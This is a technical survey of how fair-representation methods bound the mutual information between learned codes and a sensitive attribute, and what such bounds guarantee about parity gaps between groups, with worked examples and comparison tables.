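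Training therefore minimises a substitute for $I(Z;S)$. If the substitute is an upper bound, a small value proves that $I(Z;S)$ is small, whereas a lower bound can fall to zero while $I(Z;S)$ stays the same. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves that $I(Z;S)$ limits the parity gap of every consumer. A producer needs an upper bound on $I(Z;S)$ to use this theorem, which Luo and colleagues build on.

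### Splitting the information in two

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, found a way to build one from parts that a VAE already has. The information that a code carries about the record and the attribute together splits in two ways:

$$I(Z;X) + I(Z;S \mid X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X \mid S)$$

Here $I(Z;X \mid S)$ is the information that the code carries about the record within a group, averaged over the groups. If the encoder computes $Z$ from $X$ and independent noise, then $S$ has no further influence on $Z$ once $X$ is fixed, and $I(Z;S \mid X)$ is zero. That leaves

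$$I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X \mid S)$$

For the town with two postcodes, releasing the postcode gives $I(Z;X) = 0.693$ nats and $I(Z;X \mid S) = 0.500$ nats. The difference is 0.193, as before. (An encoder that also receives $S$, like the VFAE's, needs $I(Z;X,S)$ in place of $I(Z;X)$.)

An upper bound on the difference needs an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second. The VAE's divergence from the prior provides the first:

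$$I(Z;X) \le \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))\big]$$

The excess is $D_{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$, so the bound is tight when the codes of the whole population together look like the prior. A decoder that receives $s$ as well as $z$ provides the second:

$$I(Z;X \mid S) \ge H(X \mid S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(x \mid z, s)\big]$$

This one is tight when the decoder gives the exact distribution of records. Putting the two together,

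$$I(Z;S) \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))\big]}_{\text{divergence}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(x \mid z, s)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - H(X \mid S)$$

This is a true upper bound. Its last term, the entropy of the records within each group, is a property of the data, and nobody knows it for a census record with a dozen columns. Training can go ahead without it, because a constant doesn't affect how the networks are updated, but the producer never learns the value of the bound. In the town, the first two terms add up to 0.693 if the producer releases the postcode and 0.500 if they release the same code for everyone. The producer can tell that the second choice leaks 0.193 nats less than the first, but they would need to know $H(X \mid S)$ to tell that it leaks nothing.

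### The conditional VAE already minimises this bound

The first two terms of the bound sum to the loss of a VAE whose decoder receives $s$. Adding them to that loss with weight $\lambda$ multiplies it by $1+\lambda$, which doesn't change where its minimum is. So a VAE with a conditional decoder already minimises an upper bound on $I(Z;S)$ without an added penalty.

Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, observed that in practice conditioning alone does not make the codes independent enough of the attribute, and suggested imperfect optimisation and limited networks as the cause. A two-valued attribute carries at most 0.69 nats, so if the average loss is even one nat above $H(X \mid S)$, a small shortfall for a model of whole records, the bound allows the code to reveal the attribute completely.

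Moyer and colleagues' penalty does have an effect of its own, because they do not use the prior in it. They compare each person's Gaussian with the actual distribution $q(z)$, which they approximate by comparing people in pairs:

$$D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, q(z)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, q(z \mid x')\big)\big]$$

The term for each pair has an exact formula, and averaging over the pairs in a batch takes little compute. The inequality runs in the right direction, so the penalty is still an upper bound up to the unknown constant, but it can be very loose. For example, if two kinds of record are equally common, with codes centred on $-1$ and $1$ and a standard deviation of 0.25, $I(Z;X)$ can't exceed 0.69 nats. The prior gives a bound of 1.42 nats, and the pairwise average gives 16. Minimising the pairwise average pulls everyone's codes towards each other,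 regardless of group.

When a label is available, Moyer and colleagues add a network that predicts $Y$ from $Z$ and maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta I(Z;X) - \lambda I(Z;S)$$

with the same bound in place of $I(Z;S)$. The model now has three networks (encoder, decoder and predictor), and it needs $S$ only during training.

They tested the codes by training a new three-layer network to predict the attribute. On Adult, this network predicted sex with 88.2% accuracy from VFAE codes and 77.6% from theirs, while both sets of codes allowed 84.2% accuracy on income. Their codes are an improvement, but 77.6% is still above the 67.5% accuracy of always guessing the majority sex. By Fano's inequality, it means that their codes still carried at least 0.10 nats of information about sex. A consumer who based decisions on the network's guess would have a parity gap of at least 0.31 (the 10.1-point gain over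 the majority guess, divided by the minority's 32.5% share). On German credit, the two methods performed roughly equally.

### A bound that is always valid, and an adversary

Song and colleagues wanted the producer of the representation to set a limit on unfairness in advance. They maximise $I(Z;X \mid S)$, the information the code carries about records within groups, while keeping $I(Z;S)$ below that limit, $\epsilon$. They offer two substitutes for $I(Z;S)$.

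The first, $C_1$, is the VAE's divergence term on its own:

$$I(Z;S) \le I(Z;X,S) \le C_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(q(z \mid x, s) \,\|\, p(z))\big]$$

This bound is valid for any encoder and any prior, and it contains no unknown constant. But $I(Z;X,S)$ equals $I(Z;S) + I(Z;X \mid S)$, so limiting $C_1$ limits everything the code carries, including what the producer wants to keep. In one experiment on Adult, Song and colleagues set the limit on $C_1$ at 10 nats, and the trained model had $C_1 = 9.95$. Sex can account for at most 0.69 of those nats, so the bound rules out no possible value of $I(Z;S)$. A useful limit would require $C_1$ to be well below 0.69 nats, and then the code could carry almost no information about anyone. Wang and colleagues tried a softer version, increasing the weight on the divergence term, and warn that it may disrupt the model's learning because it discourages all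 dependence on the data.

The second substitute, $C_2$, uses an adversary, a classifier $r(s \mid z)$ that tries to predict the attribute from the code while the encoder trains to make it fail:

$$C_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln r(s \mid z) - \ln p(s)\big]$$

If $p(s)$ matches the true group shares, then

$$C_2 = I(Z;S) - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(q(s \mid z) \,\|\, r(s \mid z))\big]$$

where $q(s \mid z)$ is the exact probability of each group given the code. The last term is the adversary's shortfall, and it is never negative, so $C_2$ is a lower bound on $I(Z;S)$. A perfect adversary makes the two equal. Song and colleagues put it the other way round: if the shortfall is at most $\ell$, then $I(Z;S) \le C_2 + \ell$. That is true, but measuring $\ell$ requires $q(s \mid z)$, which is the thing nobody can compute. Wang and colleagues, who attach the same kind of adversary to a conditional VAE, present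 it as a lower bound from the start. An encoder can reduce $C_2$ by removing information about the attribute or by moving it to where this particular adversary can't find it.

Song and colleagues recommend $C_1$ to users who value guarantees over informative codes, and $C_2$ to users who can accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit of ideal adversarial training. A user can switch off either constraint by setting its threshold to infinity.

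### Limits instead of weights

With an ordinary penalty the producer chooses a weight, trains the model, looks at the result and tries again, since no formula connects the weight to the leakage it produces. Song and colleagues make the weights part of the training:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \min_{\text{encoder, decoder}} \; \max_{\text{adversary}} \; \Big[ R + \sum_{i=1}^{2} \lambda_i \,(C_i - \epsilon_i) \Big]$$

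$R$ is the reconstruction loss, and the producer sets the limits $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ in nats. While $C_2$ is above $\epsilon_2$, $\lambda_2$ grows, which increases the penalty on the encoder. Once $C_2$ is below $\epsilon_2$, $\lambda_2$ shrinks again. Several earlier methods, including the VFAE and the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, approximately fit the same formula with fixed values of $\lambda$.

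Learning the weights saves a lot of computation. For each limit tested, one run with learned weights gave more informative codes than the best of 25 runs with fixed weights that met the limit. The procedure provably solves the constrained problem exactly if training can search over all possible distributions. There is no such proof for neural networks of a fixed size, and a limit that is too strict may have no solution.

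To see how much information about $S$ was left, they estimated $I(Z;S)$ on test data with the expensive sums over the training set. They varied how many times the adversary updated for each update of the encoder:

| Adversary updates per encoder update | Adult: estimated $I(Z;S)$ (limit on $C_2$: 0.10) | Health: estimated $I(Z;S)$ (limit on $C_2$: 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
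| 5 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

All the estimates are within the limits. The two datasets aren't comparable, though, because the attribute on Health combines nine age bands with two sexes, making eighteen groups that can carry up to 2.89 nats.

These numbers are estimates, not upper or lower bounds. In the experiment where $C_1$ was 9.95, the estimates were 9.94 nats for $I(Z;X \mid S)$ and 0.08 for $I(Z;S)$. Their sum should be at most $C_1$, but it is 10.02. At least one of the three figures must therefore be off by a few hundredths of a nat, which is about as large as the leakage in question.

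### Replacing the decoder with a guessing game

Gupta and colleagues return to the difference $I(Z;X) - I(Z;X \mid S)$. They bound the first term with the prior, as above, but object to using a decoder for the second. A decoder has to model every feature of a record, and in practice it either becomes complicated or assumes that the features are independent given the code. They use a contrastive estimate instead. Take a person's record $x$ and the codes $z_1, \dots, z_M$ of $M$ people from the same group, one of which is the person's own code $z$. A network $f$ scores how well each code fits the record, and

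$$I(Z;X \mid S) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{e^{f(z,x,s)}}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{f(z_j,x,s)}}\right]$$

The right-hand side is large when the network can pick out the person's own code. All the candidates come from one group, so information about the group doesn't help the network pick it out.

The estimate errs in the direction that keeps the bound on $I(Z;S)$ valid, and it has no unknown constant, so here the producer can compute the whole bound. However, the estimate can't exceed $\ln M$, because the person's own score is one of the $M$ scores in the average, which limits the fraction to $M$. With 60 people from the group in a batch, the limit is 4.1 nats. If the codes carry 10 nats about records within groups, like those of Song and colleagues on Adult, the bound can't fall below 5.9 nats, even if the true value of $I(Z;S)$ is zero.

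### What should the code keep?

Gupta and colleagues also maximise $I(Y;Z \mid S)$ instead of the usual $I(Y;Z)$, the information that the code carries about the label. When $Y$ and $S$ are correlated, maximising $I(Y;Z)$ works directly against the penalty. In the first table, 50% of borrowers repay in one group and 30% in the other. A code that records only a person's group therefore has $I(Y;Z) = 0.021$ nats, so maximising $I(Y;Z)$ gives some reward for encoding the group. The same code has $I(Y;Z \mid S) = 0$, because it is the same for everyone within a group. In practice, the predictor receives $s$ along with $z$ during training, just as the conditional decoder receives $s$.

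They point out an exception to this argument. Suppose $X$ and $S$ are independent fair coin flips and $Y$ is 1 exactly when they differ. The code $Z = X$ maximises $I(Y;Z \mid S)$, because $Z$ and $S$ together determine $Y$. But a consumer who has only $Z$ can't predict $Y$ better than chance. They reply that nobody would need a fair representation in such a case, because $X$ is already independent of $S$, and they justify their choice by its performance in experiments.

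*FUNCK* (Machado de Freitas and Geiger, 2022) explains the trade-off in less artificial cases. Conditioning on $S$ can only make $Y$ easier to predict, so any code that meets a given accuracy target without $S$ also meets it with $S$. Training with the conditional predictor can therefore select from a larger set of codes, and the best of them leaks no more than the best code available without $S$. However, the code may not be accurate enough for consumers who don't have $S$, and those who use $S$ alongside $Z$ lose the protection of the data processing inequality.

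One of their experiments suggests a way round this for a producer who also supplies the predictor. They trained a predictor with the true value of $s$, then set $s$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for everyone when making predictions. This consistently reduced the parity gap compared with using the true value, and it maintained accuracy.

### A weight that breaks the bound

The objective that Gupta and colleagues actually train has one more parameter:

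$$I(Y;Z \mid S) - \beta\big(I(Z;X) - \lambda I(Z;X \mid S)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the expression in the large brackets is $I(Z;S)$. But they found that $\lambda = 2$ worked better and made it the default. Substituting the decomposition gives

$$I(Z;X) - 2I(Z;X \mid S) = I(Z;S) - I(Z;X \mid S)$$

This penalty is no longer an upper bound on $I(Z;S)$, and it can even be negative. In the town, releasing the postcode gives $0.193 - 0.500 = -0.307$, and releasing the same code for everyone gives 0. A producer who minimised only this penalty would therefore choose the postcode, which was the original example of an unfair representation. Gupta and colleagues describe their control over parity as provable, which fits their theorem about $I(Z;S)$ but not the quantity that their default settings minimise.

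The producer can fix this after training by subtracting the second estimate once instead of twice, since training already computes both estimates. This gives a valid bound, subject to the ceiling of $\ln M$ and to sampling error, but the bound may not be small enough to be useful.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, arrive at the same expression openly, as a trade-off. For a producer who doesn't know the task, they minimise $I(Z;S)$ while requiring $I(Z;X \mid S)$ to stay above some level. They call this the conditional privacy funnel. Attaching a weight $\lambda$ to the requirement gives

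$$I(Z;S) - \lambda I(Z;X \mid S) = I(Z;X) - (1+\lambda) I(Z;X \mid S)$$

so Gupta and colleagues' default is the funnel with $\lambda = 1$. One extra nat about the attribute is acceptable if it brings more than one extra nat about the rest of the record. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues vary the total weight $1+\lambda$ from 1 to 50. At 50, an extra 0.02 nats about the record is enough to justify a whole nat about the attribute.

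For a known task they propose the conditional fairness bottleneck. It keeps $I(Y;Z \mid S)$ above some level and minimises everything else, both the information about $S$ and the information about $X$ that has no bearing on $Y$:

$$I(Z;S) + I(Z;X \mid S,Y) - \lambda I(Y;Z \mid S) = I(Z;X) - (1+\lambda) I(Y;Z \mid S)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is an upper bound on $I(Z;S)$, and a producer could compute it because its only constant, $H(Y \mid S)$, is easy to estimate from counts. But minimising it with $\lambda = 0$ leads to a code that carries no information. Any larger $\lambda$ makes the code useful, but the expression is then no longer an upper bound on $I(Z;S)$.

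Both methods are easy to implement, and neither needs an adversary. The funnel is a VAE in which only the decoder receives $s$, with extra weight on reconstruction. The bottleneck replaces the decoder with a predictor of $Y$ that receives $s$. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the bottleneck to networks of connected people, where a person's links, as well as their own record, can reveal the attribute.

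### How the methods compare in practice

Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on Adult, with sex as the attribute, and on Health, with age in nine bands as the attribute. They trained each method at many settings, used a small neural network as the consumer of the codes, and plotted accuracy against the parity gap. They scored each method by the area of the region it can reach on this plot. Only a classifier that started from every true label and changed as few of them as possible to meet each limit on the gap would score 1.

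| Method | Adult | Health | Uses the task's labels to build the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.307 | 0.319 | Yes |
| Song and colleagues, fixed weights | 0.251 | 0.202 | No |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.182 | 0.191 | Yes |
| Madras and colleagues (adversary) | 0.155 | – | Yes |

Gupta and colleagues' method also performed best on both datasets with four other kinds of consumer, including random forests and support vector machines. They argue that Song and colleagues' limit on $C_1$ removes information about $X$ in general, so the codes can't reach high accuracy even when the producer would accept a larger gap. They argue that Moyer and colleagues' method does worse because it maximises $I(Y;Z)$, which conflicts with the penalty.

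Further experiments on Adult support both design choices. With the decoder in place of the contrastive estimate, accuracy was high but so was the parity gap. With $I(Y;Z)$ in place of $I(Y;Z \mid S)$, the gap could still fall, but with a larger loss of accuracy. These experiments used $\lambda = 1$, so they concern the version that is a bound, whereas the scores in the table come from $\lambda = 2$.

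There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Moyer and colleagues designed their method for full independence and gave no settings for a trade-off, so Gupta and colleagues had to choose the range themselves. More importantly, as the last column shows, three of the methods used the labels of the task on which the consumer was then tested. The method of Song and colleagues didn't, and it still came second on both datasets. This difference matters to a producer who doesn't know the task and so can't use the method in the first row.

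Tracing the whole trade-off can take relatively little compute. Gupta and colleagues trained one model for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), then changed $\beta$ in 29 small steps, training for 20 more epochs after each. This took 780 epochs in total and matched the results of 30 separate models, which took 6,000.

On Adult, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues found that a random forest predicted sex with 60–64% accuracy from their funnel's codes and 81–95% accuracy from VFAE codes. They estimated $I(Z;S)$ at 0.01–0.08 nats for the funnel and 0.28–0.44 nats for the VFAE, out of the roughly 0.63 nats that sex carries on this dataset. They suggest that the VFAE leaks because its encoder receives $s$ directly, and Machado de Freitas and Geiger make the same conjecture about their own comparison. The funnel's low figures may understate its leakage. Always guessing the majority sex would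 be right 67% of the time, so a forest with 60–64% accuracy is a poor test of leakage. The estimates of $I(Z;S)$ come from MINE, a neural estimator that maximises a lower bound, so the true values could be higher.

Machado de Freitas and Geiger report less favourable results from more than 6,000 models trained on four datasets (Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and a set of credit-card clients). They use one formula with different weights for the funnel, the bottleneck and a new method that combines the two by keeping information about both the record and a label. The bottleneck had the smallest parity gap on most of the datasets, but its codes lost most of the information about the original records. The methods that preserved the records leaked more about the attribute, and Machado de Freitas and Geiger describe the overall leakage as substantial. Codes with too many dimensions leaked more without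 being much more accurate. On German credit, which has only 1,000 people, they couldn't learn useful codes.

Codes built for one task leak the least. This is a problem because a fair representation is mainly meant for a producer who doesn't know who will use the data, and who therefore has to keep as much of the record as possible.

### Matched pairs against shuffled pairs

All the upper bounds so far work by limiting what the code carries about $X$. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, bound the information between two variables directly. Applied to $Z$ and $S$, their bound compares matched pairs (a person's code with that person's attribute) with shuffled pairs (a person's code with someone else's attribute):

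$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\ln q(s \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\ln q(s \mid z)\big]$$

If $q(s \mid z)$ is the exact conditional probability, this quantity is always at least $I(Z;S)$, with equality only when $Z$ and $S$ are independent. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The pairwise average of Moyer and colleagues is the same bound applied to $Z$ and $X$, where the conditional distribution is exact because it is the encoder itself.

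For $Z$ and $S$ the exact conditional isn't available, and a network $r(s \mid z)$ has to learn it. Cheng and colleagues state that the result is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The town, where the true $I(Z;S)$ is 0.193 nats, shows what can happen. The table gives the adversary's $C_2$ and the learned version of CLUB for networks with different degrees of confidence in the likelier group:

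| Network's confidence | Adversary's $C_2$ | Learned CLUB |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the postcode) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.101 | 0.122 |
| 80% (correct) | 0.193 | 0.416 |
| 95% | 0.053 | 0.883 |

$C_2$ never exceeds the true value. CLUB far exceeds it when the network is right or overconfident, falls below it when the network is underconfident, and is zero when the network has learned nothing.

Cheng and colleagues prove two results about when the learned version can be trusted. It is an upper bound on $I(Z;S)$ if the learned distribution is closer, in KL divergence, to the actual joint distribution than to the product of the marginals. If that fails, but the learned conditional is within $\varepsilon$ of the exact one, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $I(Z;S)$. In both cases $I(Z;S)$ is at most the estimate plus $\varepsilon$. This bound has the same form as Song and colleagues' guarantee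 for the adversary, and the same weakness, since measuring $\varepsilon$ requires the exact conditional.

The error can be large. A producer can also model the codes given the attribute, $q(z \mid s)$, and Cheng and colleagues use Gaussians for the learned conditional in their simulations. In the grid from the discussion of MMD, one group has the even points and the other has the odd ones. Gaussians fitted to the two groups are almost identical, so CLUB gives about 0.0003 nats. The true mutual information is 0.69 nats, because the code reveals everyone's group.

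In simulations with 20-dimensional Gaussian data and known mutual information, CLUB mostly overestimated the true value and the lower-bound methods mostly underestimated it. CLUB had the smallest error overall. Cheng and colleagues also tested CLUB in training, by separating the content of images from their source and then classifying digits from a source whose labels the model hadn't seen. In the transfer from plain handwritten digits to a modified set, CLUB reached 93.7% accuracy, against 88.4% for the best lower bound and 76.4% for a learned version of the prior-based bound. They name fairness as a possible application but don't test it.

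*FairEnc* (2026), a model that detects glaucoma from eye images and text, also uses CLUB as its fairness penalty, on the grounds that a lower bound can collapse without restricting the true dependence. This criticism of lower bounds is correct, but the learned version of CLUB collapses in the same way in the first row of the town example. CLUB also shares the inconvenience of adversarial training, because its extra network has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step.

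### The substitutes side by side

All the methods need $S$ during training. The last column lists what else they need.

| Method | Quantity penalised | Upper bound on $I(Z;S)$? | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyer and colleagues | Pairwise divergence minus conditional reconstruction | Yes, up to the unknown constant $H(X \mid S)$ | Decoder; labels optional |
| Song and colleagues, $C_1$ | Divergence from the prior | Yes, but it also covers $I(Z;X \mid S)$ | Decoder |
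| Song and colleagues, $C_2$; Wang and colleagues | Adversary's log-likelihood | No, a lower bound unless the adversary is perfect | Decoder, adversary |
| Gupta and colleagues, $\lambda = 1$ | Divergence from the prior minus contrastive estimate | Yes | Labels, scoring network |
| Gupta and colleagues, $\lambda = 2$ (default) | The same, with the contrastive estimate counted twice | No | Labels, scoring network |
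| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, funnel | $I(Z;S) - \lambda I(Z;X \mid S)$ | Only at $\lambda = 0$ | Decoder |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, bottleneck | $I(Z;S) + I(Z;X \mid S,Y) - \lambda I(Y;Z \mid S)$ | Only at $\lambda = 0$ | Labels |
| Cheng and colleagues, learned CLUB | Log-likelihood of matched pairs minus shuffled pairs | Only if the learned conditional is accurate enough | Extra network, trained in alternation with the encoder |

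## What does low mutual information promise about later decisions?

The data processing inequality guarantees that a consumer's decisions carry at most as many nats about $S$ as the representation does. But lenders and regulators care about approval rates, and the inequality alone doesn't convert a limit in nats into a limit on the difference in those rates between groups. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025), for example, treats a limit $\epsilon$ on the mutual information as a relaxed form of demographic parity. If $\epsilon = 0.1$ nats and the two groups are of equal size, the parity gap can be as large as 0.44.

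Gupta and colleagues proved that mutual information limits the parity gap that any consumer can produce from $Z$. The worst gap equals the total variation distance between the groups' codes, and they bound that distance using mutual information.

### The worst consumer

Write $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the distributions of $Z$ in the two groups. Whatever consumers do with $Z$, they end up with a rule $h(z)$, the probability of approving a person with code $z$. The rule might come from a neural network trained on income, or from someone who wants to discriminate. Its parity gap is

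$$\left|\sum_z h(z)\,\big(P_1(z) - P_0(z)\big)\right|$$

To make this as large as possible, the consumer should approve every code that is more common in group 1 and reject every other code. The sum then equals the total variation distance, so

$$\max_h \; \text{parity gap} = TV(P_0, P_1)$$

This argument doesn't depend on which label the consumer trained on. The label affects which $h$ they choose, but no choice of $h$ can exceed the maximum.

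The argument predates the theorem about mutual information. Madras and colleagues define the distance as the largest difference between the groups on any yes-or-no test, and observe that a consumer's classifier is one such test. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson express the same limit using the balanced error rate, the average of the two groups' error rates when someone predicts $S$ from $Z$. The worst gap is one minus twice the lowest achievable balanced error rate. The rule that produces this gap approves everyone with a given code if people with that code are at least as likely to have $S=1$ as people in general. In the town with two postcodes, this rule approves everyone from North. Used to predict $S$, it is wrong for 20% of each group, so the gap is $1 - 2(0.2) = 0.6$.

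The worst parity gap equals the total variation distance, although Luo and colleagues reject that distance as a basis for guarantees because they know of no function that connects it to the gap. The distance is hard to measure, however. When codes consist of many real numbers, a producer can only try particular tests, each of which gives a lower bound on the distance. Mutual information has computable upper bounds, such as the VAE's divergence term, and this is a good reason to use it to bound the gap.

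### From nats to gaps

Let $\pi$ be the share of people with $S=1$, and let $M = (1-\pi)P_0 + \pi P_1$ be the distribution of codes in the whole population. Mutual information is the average divergence of the groups from the population:

$$I(Z;S) = (1-\pi)\,D_{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \pi\, D_{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, M)$$

*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) calls the right-hand side a skewed Jensen–Shannon divergence. Pinsker's inequality, in the form that *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) uses, relates each term to total variation:

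$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \ge 2\,TV(P,Q)^2$$

Write $\Delta$ for $TV(P_0,P_1)$, the worst gap. Since $M$ is a mixture of the two groups, $P_0$ is at distance $\pi\Delta$ from it and $P_1$ is at distance $(1-\pi)\Delta$. Therefore

$$I(Z;S) \ge 2(1-\pi)\pi^2\Delta^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)^2\Delta^2 = 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^2$$

and, turned round,

$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Z;S)}{2\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

For groups of equal size, the ceiling on the gap is $\sqrt{2I}$. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, a producer has to reduce $I(Z;S)$ to 0.005 nats. Because of the square root, halving the ceiling requires cutting the information to a quarter.

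The version that Gupta and colleagues published is looser:

$$I(Z;S) \ge (1-\pi)\,f(\pi\Delta) + \pi\, f\big((1-\pi)\Delta\big), \qquad f(V) = \frac{V^2}{2} + \frac{V^4}{36} + \frac{V^6}{288}$$

(Their $f$ has a different expression for large $V$, but it never applies here.) The result is loose because the first step of their proof bounds the gap by $\sum_z |P_1(z) - P_0(z)|$, which is twice the total variation distance. In the town, $P_1 - P_0$ is 0.6 for North and $-0.6$ for South, so this step caps the gap at 1.2, even though two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A consumer who approves people from North widens the gap, but approving people from South as well would cancel the increase. Using half the sum, as above, roughly halves the final ceiling.

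For groups of equal size we can also calculate the ceiling exactly. Reducing a code to the worst consumer's yes-or-no decision keeps the gap and can't add information, so the least informative code with a given gap has only two values. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) gives the minimum, which in the present notation is

$$I(Z;S) \ge \tfrac{1+\Delta}{2}\ln(1+\Delta) + \tfrac{1-\Delta}{2}\ln(1-\Delta)$$

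The three ceilings for equal groups are:

| $I(Z;S)$ in nats | Published ceiling | Sharper ceiling | Exact ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.193 (the town) | none | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The published theorem no longer limits the gap once mutual information reaches about 0.127 nats. The simple square-root formula stays close to the exact answer. The town's gap of 0.6 is the largest possible for any code with 0.193 nats of mutual information.

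*Provably Fair Representations* contained the exact result for equal groups four years before Gupta and colleagues presented the link between mutual information and the parity gap as new. It states the result as a bound in terms of the conditional entropy $H(S \mid Z)$, which equals $\ln 2 - I(Z;S)$ for equal groups. But if one group is twice as large as the other, this bound allows a gap of 0.5 even when $Z$ and $S$ are independent. Gupta and colleagues' theorem gives a ceiling of zero at independence for groups of any size.

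### Less information can mean a larger gap

There is a limit in the other direction too. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) shows that for equal groups $I(Z;S)$ is at most $\Delta \ln 2$, and *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) generalises such bounds to unequal weights, which here gives

$$I(Z;S) \le \Delta\, H(S)$$

If a code carries a lot of information about $S$, some decision rule based on it must have a large gap between groups. But the upper and lower limits on the worst gap are far apart. With 0.1 nats of information and groups of equal size, the worst gap could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.44.

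Suppose a population has two equal groups and we compare two codes. Code A reveals the group of 14.4% of people with certainty and carries no information about anyone else's group. Its mutual information with group is 0.1 nats, and its worst gap is 0.144. Code B assigns one value to 65.7% of group 1 and 34.3% of group 0, and a second value to everyone else. Its mutual information is only 0.05 nats, but its worst gap is 0.31. A producer who replaced A with B would halve the mutual information and more than double the worst gap. Gupta and colleagues are right that limiting $I(Z;S)$ monotonically limits parity, but only the upper bound on the gap falls monotonically, and the gap itself can rise.

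### Small groups get the least protection

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ in the bound is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.0475 when one group makes up 5% of the population. Suppose a rule approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other, a gap of 0.8. The decisions carry roughly 0.37 nats of information about $S$ if the groups are equal in size, and roughly 0.08 nats if the favoured group is 5% of the population.

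The drop occurs because $I(Z;S)$ is an average of divergences weighted by group size. With equal groups, 50% of all people are approved, and each group's rate diverges from that by 0.37 nats. With a 5% minority, the overall approval rate is 14%. The majority's rate of 10% diverges from it by only 0.007 nats. The minority's rate of 90% diverges by 1.46 nats, but its weight is 0.05, so it contributes only 0.073 nats. The total is the same if the rule favours the majority instead. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, note a similar effect in prediction, where the overall error can be small even if the error for a minority is large.

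| Smaller group's share | Largest possible $I(Z;S)$ | $I(Z;S)$ that guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 | Ceiling on the gap at 0.005 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 33% (women in Adult) | 0.64 | 0.0044 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.00095 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |

The high ceilings in the lower rows reflect gaps that can occur, not a loose inequality. When a group is 1% of the population, a rule that approves 75% of its members and 25% of everyone else has only 0.0054 nats of mutual information with group membership.

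Kernel penalties also give a weaker guarantee when one group is small, and the loss is larger than for mutual information. The constant $c$ in the HSIC bound of Shkabrii and colleagues rises from 2.8 for two equal groups to 14.9 when one of them is 5% of the population. That is a factor of about five, compared with about 2.3 for mutual information.

Dividing $I(Z;S)$ by $H(S)$ only partly corrects for group size. For the 90% and 10% rule, the ratio is 53% when the groups are equal and 40% when one of them is 5% of the population. It is better to weight people in the penalty so that both groups count equally. The rule's weighted information is then 0.37 nats whatever the true shares, and the ceiling on the gap is always $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the weighted information. The adversary of Madras and colleagues does something similar, because its objective averages the errors within each group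 before combining them. For a perfect adversary, the objective equals the worst gap, even if one group is tiny. An estimate based on a few hundred people will still be noisy, though, because weighting doesn't add data.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the parity gap is the largest difference in approval rates between any two of them. Gupta and colleagues prove that

$$I(Z;S) \ge f(\alpha\Delta)$$

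where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share. Since $f(V)$ is about $V^2/2$, this gives a ceiling of roughly $\sqrt{2I}/\alpha$, which grows very quickly as $\alpha$ shrinks.

We can do better by looking at one pair of groups at a time. Take groups $i$ and $j$, with shares $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$. The information about everyone's group is at least the information about which of the two a member of the pair belongs to, multiplied by the pair's share of the population:

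$$I(Z;S) \ge (\pi_i + \pi_j)\; I(Z;S \mid S \in \{i,j\})$$

Applying the two-group bound within the pair gives

$$I(Z;S) \ge \frac{2\pi_i\pi_j}{\pi_i+\pi_j}\,\Delta_{ij}^2 \ge \alpha\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the worst gap between the two groups. The ceiling for any pair is therefore at most $\sqrt{I/\alpha}$.

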